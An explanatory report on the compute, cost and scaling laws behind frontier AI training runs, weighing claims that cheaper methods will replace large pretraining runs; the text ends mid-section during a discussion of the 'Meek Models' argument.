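# The Scale of Frontier AI Training Runs, and Whether Cheaper Methods Will Replace Them

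## What a large training run is, and what the claim says

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer makes it through a training run, a single large calculation over a vast body of text that usually occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In recent years the most capable models, known as frontier models, have come from ever larger runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of training today's frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers and executives think this growth is ending and that methods needing far less capital will take over within a few years. Others expect developers to use a thousand times more compute.

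### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model receives text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. During pretraining, the first and historically the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V4 Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, so the software must have adjusted the parameters at least about 350,000 times.

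Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It trained each on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to a score for the result. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to reproduce the specialists' outputs, a technique called distillation.

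Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A model is trained once, but every question a user asks adds to the cost of inference, and bigger models generally cost more to run. In late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

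### Counting the compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. For pretraining, a short rule gives a good estimate:

**pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The AI developer Magic explains the six in a footnote to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For each token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

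The word "active" matters a great deal. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Each of its layers holds 385 of them and sends any given token through seven. Magic downloaded the model's published files, added up the parameters that a token actually uses, and got 48.9 billion. So the sum is

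6 × 48.9 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give an answer about 33 times too high. The rule ignores most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, because that depends on how long the training texts were. Magic describes this as a minority of the total compute for the models it compared. The rule also excludes the compute used in post-training.

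The rule also shows why a small model can still require a large training run. A developer who halves the active parameters and doubles the tokens uses the same amount of compute. Much of the confusion in the argument over scale comes from people discussing model size when the question is about compute, or the reverse.

### Three different bills

Published figures for what AI "costs" run from half a million dollars to more than a trillion, mostly because they refer to different things.

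The smallest figure covers only the final run, meaning the chip time used to train the one model the developer kept. Magic gives about $0.5 million for a run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and about $4 million for one ten times larger. At those rates, V4 Pro's pretraining would cost roughly $25–30 million, though DeepSeek's chips and prices may differ from Magic's.

Developers also do research before a large training run. To test a single change to its method, Magic trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute. It tries a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale run every few months. Large developers experiment on a much larger scale. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. *Forecasting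 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

Data centres are the largest expense. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has committed $1.4 trillion to new ones, but these will also serve its users for years. Sutskever similarly told Patel that much of the money AI companies raise is for inference. Even a system built for training lasts longer than any one run. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, projects that a leading training system in 2028 would cost $140 billion and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 5,000 times the figure for V4 Pro. By the essay's numbers, that run would take 39 days at the chips' top speed, or perhaps a few months in practice, and the system could then be used for other work. We can therefore learn very little about which developer is more efficient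 by comparing the cost of a $4 million run with that of a $140 billion data centre.

### Who made the claim, and who denies it

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the field was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quoted him and noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. VentureBeat presented the remark as the end of relentless scaling and gave cost as one reason, while admitting that Altman hadn't mentioned it.

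Altman made a narrower point, which The Decoder's *Large language models* reported as a remark about parameters. He objected to the fixation on parameter count, compared it to the old race for faster clock speeds in computer chips, and allowed that the count might still "trend up". That point held up well for a while. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though it warned that its GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two. But Altman can't be cited as predicting the end of large runs. More recently, at Stanford, he said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

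Sutskever made his version of the claim in December 2024, after leaving OpenAI and co-founding the startup Safe Superintelligence. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he told NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in a talk excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computers keep improving but data is limited, because "we have but one internet". Cost was not part of his argument. He had changed his mind since a 2023 interview in which, as Understanding AI recalled, he called the data situation "still quite good".

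A year later he broadened his argument. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. But he conceded that much more compute helps in building the very best system, which weakens the case for citing him as predicting cheap AI. According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

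Sara Hooker, formerly of Google and the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes the broadest attack in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Her best-known examples are small models that beat much larger, older ones, such as Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the essay, she plotted two years of entries on a public leaderboard and found the same pattern throughout. She also argues that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, are reliable for pretraining loss but not for useful tasks. She credits much of the progress to cheap techniques applied after pretraining.

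Her comparisons show that much smaller models can now match old performance levels, but they can't show what the newer techniques would have done for a model of Falcon's size. They also count only parameters, while training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens and so depends equally on the amount of training data.

In February 2026, while announcing $50 million for a startup that bets on efficient methods, Hooker predicted that no frontier lab would quadruple the size of its model within the next year, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). Her prediction will be hard to check because the leading American labs mostly keep their models' sizes secret. That month she also told an interviewer that scaling laws "are broken now", in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026).

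Microsoft's AI division takes the opposite view. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote from June 2026, the speaker said "the scaling laws are holding" and forecast "three more orders of magnitude of compute" for frontier models in the next few years. The speaker also said that the compute used to train frontier models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, which is a little over sixfold a year. At that pace, another thousandfold increase would take just under four years. But the forecast is for compute "applied to" frontier models, which is loose enough to include RL and perhaps inference, so it doesn't commit Microsoft to a pretraining run a thousand times larger. In the same keynote, the speaker promoted a coding model with just 5 billion parameters because it was cheap to run, so Microsoft evidently sees no conflict between forecasting much more compute and offering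 small models.

### Four predictions

The claim that large runs are ending combines several predictions that can come true separately: the largest runs stop growing, pretraining loses some of its share of compute to other stages, reaching a fixed level of capability becomes cheap, and developers with low budgets build the best models.

Evidence that the largest training runs have stopped growing would come from their compute each year and from the money and electricity already committed to the next ones. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who argued in 2024 that there is a limit, asking whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth could also slow without stopping. *Slowdown After 2028* has compute growing 3.55-fold a year while budgets rise, and 1.4-fold a year from better chips alone once budgets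 level off. Public releases are a poor guide to the size of the largest runs because a developer may never sell its largest model. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and then used it to improve the smaller Sonnet instead of releasing it. Understanding AI doubted that this was the whole story and suspected that the larger model's performance was also underwhelming.

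The claim could mean that pretraining will take a smaller share of training compute. Checking this requires knowing how developers divide compute between stages, which they seldom publish. Sutskever told Patel that developers now use more compute for RL than for pretraining, but he was repeating what people were saying on Twitter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a commercial hint of the shift, reporting that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. Even if the shift is real, total compute could still rise, and a developer without much capital would be no better off.

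**Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less compute or money over time.** Hooker's small models are evidence of this, as is Magic's result that its base model predicts unseen text about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with roughly one-fiftieth of the pretraining compute. Few people on either side dispute the trend. But it doesn't prove that frontier models are getting cheap too, because a rich developer can use the same savings to build a better model for the same money.

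**Low-budget developers build the best models.** This is the most ambitious of the four claims, and only a comparison with the leading models of the same date can test it. Magic's $4 million model, after a short round of RL, solved 72% of a set of unpublished competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 65%, Anthropic's Claude 5.1 98%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 100%. The other models had presumably received far more RL, so the scores may understate the quality of Magic's pretraining, but they also suggest that a cheap base model isn't enough to lead. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

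In a weaker version of the claim, cheap models never take the lead but come close enough that the difference stops mattering. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a similar argument, based on diminishing returns to compute in both training and inference. The test of this version is how large the capability gap between expensive and cheap models is, and whether it shrinks. The strong version requires a model that beats all its contemporaries, from a developer that spent little on both its experiments and the final run and did not train the model on the outputs of someone else's expensive model.

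## How large training runs have become, and what they cost

The leading American developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so almost every figure for a frontier run is an outsider's estimate. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models. It labels a compute figure "Confident" if it expects the figure to be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. The compute behind frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold error would misplace a model on that trend by nearly a year and a half.

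### Estimating a run from the outside

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure on Epoch AI's list of large models.

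OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4. In such cases analysts work from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, the chip often waits for data from its own memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that it reaches.

For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, cites leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis. The leak suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 95 days is 8.2 million seconds. If the chips had never waited, the total would have been

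25,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate, also based on hardware and duration, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilisation of about a third. A utilisation of 25% would give 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 45% would give 2.9 × 10²⁵, so if the leak is right, the estimate can't be far off.

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. If an outsider doesn't know which format a developer used, their estimate of a training run's compute can be off by a factor of two from this alone.

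Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is a statement about its cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without cost information, the researchers have to guess a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. Their estimate is the median across benchmarks. When they tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. They didn't use it on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would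 predict.

### What Grok 4 cost

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the best example of how to calculate a training run's cost. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had said about its previous model, Grok 3, and about how far it had scaled up since. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip per hour, the run cost about $490 million.

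The researchers also estimated the cost by charging the run for the share of the chips' useful life it used and adding electricity, which again gave $490 million. To estimate electricity use, they multiplied the chip-hours by the H100's maximum draw of 0.7 kilowatts, by 2.03 to include other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum. The result was 310 gigawatt-hours. At their assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost $25–62 million, at most an eighth of the total, and the rest was for chips.

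Both dollar figures depend on the same 246 million hours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The hours are based on statements by xAI that the researchers describe as "often vague". They are also somewhat hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much computation in 246 million hours, the H100s would have needed to reach 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, far above the one-third implied for GPT-4. If xAI used 8-bit numbers, 29% of the 8-bit peak would have been enough. The Grok 4 run clearly cost several hundred million dollars, but nobody outside the company can give a much more exact figure.

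### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known runs of this period.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Hardware and xAI's statements |
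| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | A remark about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, probably too low | 3 or more | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Speculation from smaller Claude models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | xAI's statements |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown | OpenAI's circumstances |

The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. It comes from the benchmark method, which infers compute from performance and so underestimates any model that performs worse than its compute would suggest, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for its pretraining, and says in a footnote that the training cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's. Grok 4 got about 10²⁴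 FLOP for each million dollars. At that rate, those costs would put GPT-4.5 between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three to eight times the benchmark figure. The higher range also fits better with OpenAI's earlier practice of raising training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

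Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of running estimates updated in November, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold overall. Training cost has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, and better chips explain the difference almost exactly. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. The rest of the growth in compute came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

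The largest training runs may recently have grown somewhat more slowly than the average since 2020. In the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest known run grew 24-fold, or 3.9-fold a year. That is just below Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the trend, which is fourfold to sixfold a year. However, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of these two models.

### Two and a half years near GPT-4's scale

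The slowdown was much sharper among the models that people considered the best. Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied that compute by 56 over the same period. The trend line for the largest runs kept rising because it tracks the models with the most compute, whether or not they perform best. xAI's Grok 4 is one of these high-compute models, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

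The threefold limit is uncertain, because the top of the estimated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly five times GPT-4's compute and o3 has no published estimate. But even if both models used five times as much compute as GPT-4, they would be far below the old trend.

Developers had plenty of new chips in these years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. OpenAI needed most of this capacity for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, which he said "would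 be pretty irresponsible" when it needed them to answer users' requests and run experiments. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was probably the only single site large enough for such a run. Any other company would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient.

Reinforcement learning had also become a cheaper way to improve a model, so the shortage of chips wasn't the only reason to wait. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the companies, because both are consistent with smaller runs and with a pause that could end once developers had more chips and had used up the cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

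### Whether large runs returned in 2026

Josh You expected to wait until 2027 for a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP. There are reasons to think one came sooner.

The hardware formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs behind the models of 2026, on the following assumptions. Each leading developer had something like 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and set aside 300 megawatts for pretraining. That is enough to power about 200,000 H100s and their supporting equipment. The developer trained in 8-bit numbers, at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, with 40% utilisation for three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

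200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Replacing the 200,000 H100s with 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips gives the same result. At the hourly price used for Grok 4, the run would cost roughly $900 million.

All these inputs are guesses about what developers would sensibly do, and the number format matters most. With 16-bit numbers, the total falls to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than Grok 4 used. But developers did have the chips. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's explorer, 200,000 H100s would have been about 11% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and 17% of Anthropic's, so committing that many to a run, which looked irresponsible a year earlier, had become a fairly modest sacrifice. Single sites had grown as well. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data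 centre could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, in the 90 to 100 days that the original took.

A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 62 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which is growth of just under fourfold a year over three years. At the long-run trend of fivefold a year, the largest runs would have reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026. Even if the 1.3 × 10²⁷ estimate is right, the largest runs are growing quickly but falling a little behind that trend.

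In April 2026, according to the blogger alby13 (2026), Musk said that his company, by then called SpaceXAI, was training seven models at once at its new Colossus 2 data centre. The largest had 10 trillion parameters, 20 times as many as the current Grok, and would need about two months of pretraining. We can't work out the compute from the total parameter count alone. If each token used an eighth of the parameters, or 1.25 trillion, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 133 trillion training tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. With fewer tokens or fewer active parameters, the model could take much less compute.

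Colossus 2 could handle such a run. Lee expected it to have more than double Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, enough for around 10²⁷ FLOP a month if SpaceXAI used all of it for one model. With seven models in training, the largest would get only part of that capacity.

Public records don't yet confirm any of this. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may be out of date. It also named an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, as the world's largest, with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, but by November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. A run also counts as known only if its developer reveals enough for someone to estimate its size.

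Large pretraining runs probably returned in 2026, using between one and three times Grok 4's compute, but small runs continued too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, also a 2026 model, took less than half of GPT-4's compute to pretrain, so prominent models of the same year may differ in compute by a factor of more than 100.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

Even a $900 million run would be a small part of what a leading developer spends on compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), and models that were never released. The $5 billion figure is partly an inference. The reported accounts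 showed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for the year's depreciation of research hardware, and Denain and Wu doubled the second number, assuming that OpenAI was spreading the hardware cost over two years.

They then repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Because companies spend the money before they release a model, they matched a year of each company's spending to the models it released in the year beginning one quarter later. To estimate the cost of the final training runs, they divided each model's estimated FLOP by a chip's effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, including about $32 million (22.6%) on final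 runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million (12.3%) on final runs.

MiniMax's share for final runs is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. The percentages also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Neither problem changes the finding that all three companies spent most of the money on work other than final runs.

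Total spending has since grown rapidly. Epoch AI cited projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and later reported that the company had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the latest rise reflects higher prices. The research firm Sacra notes that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margins mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

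Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from the rest, so nobody can calculate an Anthropic figure comparable to OpenAI's 9.6%.

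A model can therefore be expensive to develop even if its final training run was cheap. For example, GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the experiments had grown. Those experiments are hard to skip. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. Also, if a developer uses a large, expensive model to write the training data for a small one, the small model's final run looks cheap only because the large model's cost isn't counted.

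Compute is only part of an AI company's spending. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Nearly $3 billion went to salaries and everything else.

Charging a company's entire research budget to its latest model would be just as misleading. Experiments produce knowledge that the developer reuses in later models, and some of it reaches competitors through publications, rumours or the models' outputs. Denain and Wu point out that a company some way behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only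 three companies, with wide error bars on each, so they can't show how much research spending a follower avoids by using what the leader has learned.

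## What more pretraining compute buys

Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger pretraining run will lower a model's loss. They know much less about how valuable that reduction is, and this uncertainty causes most of the disagreement about large runs.

### The Chinchilla law

The standard formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

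**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters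 to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, over seven points better than Gopher.

The formula also shows how much more compute would lower the loss. If size and data grow equally, each grows as the square root of compute. The size penalty then shrinks as compute^−0.17 and the data penalty as compute^−0.14, so their sum shrinks roughly as compute^−0.15. For Chinchilla, the loss above the floor is 0.25. Ten times the compute would lower it by about 30%, to 0.17. A hundred times the compute would lower it by about half, to 0.12, but the total loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.81.

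The numbers in the published Chinchilla formula were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. A member of the original team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The corrected formula is 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366, which gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

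With the corrected exponents, the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute^−0.18. Ten times the compute removes about 34% of it, and a hundred times removes about 56%. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute, whereas the original exponents implied about 90 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different body of text and got exponents of 0.353 for both model size and data, which give almost the same result as the corrected ones.

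A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it isn't the best choice for every purpose. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek used about 675 tokens per active parameter for V4 Pro, partly because its mixture-of-experts design needs more data. The blogger Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that about 240 tokens per active parameter is best for a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time, close to V4 Pro's proportion. By that estimate, DeepSeek used nearly three times as much data per active parameter as would give the lowest loss for a given training budget.

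### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to connect loss with success at a task. Suppose an answer is correct only if every one of its T tokens is correct, and that the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. Then

**accuracy = e^(−loss × T)**

where "loss" means the part above the floor. The table shows what happens when this loss falls from 0.01 to 0.005 per token.

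| Tokens that must all be right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The same improvement is barely noticeable on the short task, very valuable on the middle one and still not enough for the long one. Real AI models can correct some of their mistakes, so the last row is too pessimistic. But this simplified model still explains why a user can find a new release useless or transformative, depending on how hard their work is.

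A model can also gain a new skill with little change in its average loss. For example, very little text involves elementary arithmetic, so learning the rules of arithmetic lowers a model's average loss only slightly.

Pretraining loss does not always predict how well a model performs on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a formula that accurately predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. Differences in training data may explain some of the conflict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that pretraining loss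 corresponds closely to capability, even across different model designs, as long as the models are trained on the same data. We should therefore be wary of using loss to compare models from different companies, which train on different data.

Some of the most pessimistic figures come from tests with a maximum score. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that at the frontier, ten times the compute adds only 1–2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But its fitted curve levels off near 95%, and any curve with a ceiling must flatten as it gets close. Small gains on MMLU-Pro therefore don't show that models are running out of improvement, because the test is running out of room to measure it.

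### What carries through post-training

Users almost never see a base model, so spending more to lower pretraining loss is worthwhile only if the advantage survives post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law for pretraining and RL. With the same amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more problems on the first attempt. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster as RL continued. RL contributed more directly to first-attempt success, while the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts depended more on pretraining.

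The same law implies that a developer with a larger total budget should give a larger share to RL. That supports the prediction that pretraining's share of compute will fall, but not the prediction that pretraining will stop growing. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to Chinchilla's recommendation.

The results of RL depend on more than the base model's size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applied the same RL method to two families of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The same formula described both families, and in both the gain in learning efficiency from a larger model levelled off. But Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model reached about 59% on unseen mathematics problems, while Llama's 70-billion-parameter model reached about 50%, presumably because their developers used different data and methods. All of these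 models are much smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so it's uncertain whether the levelling-off also occurs at that scale.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage of a large budget. They imagine two developers who each start with a $1,000 training run, one of which keeps its budget fixed while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. For both developers, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as useful. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by these algorithmic gains, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second.

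With the loss above the floor falling as compute^−0.155, the gap between the two models after t years, as a fraction of the loss above the floor that both started with, is

**gap = 3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)**

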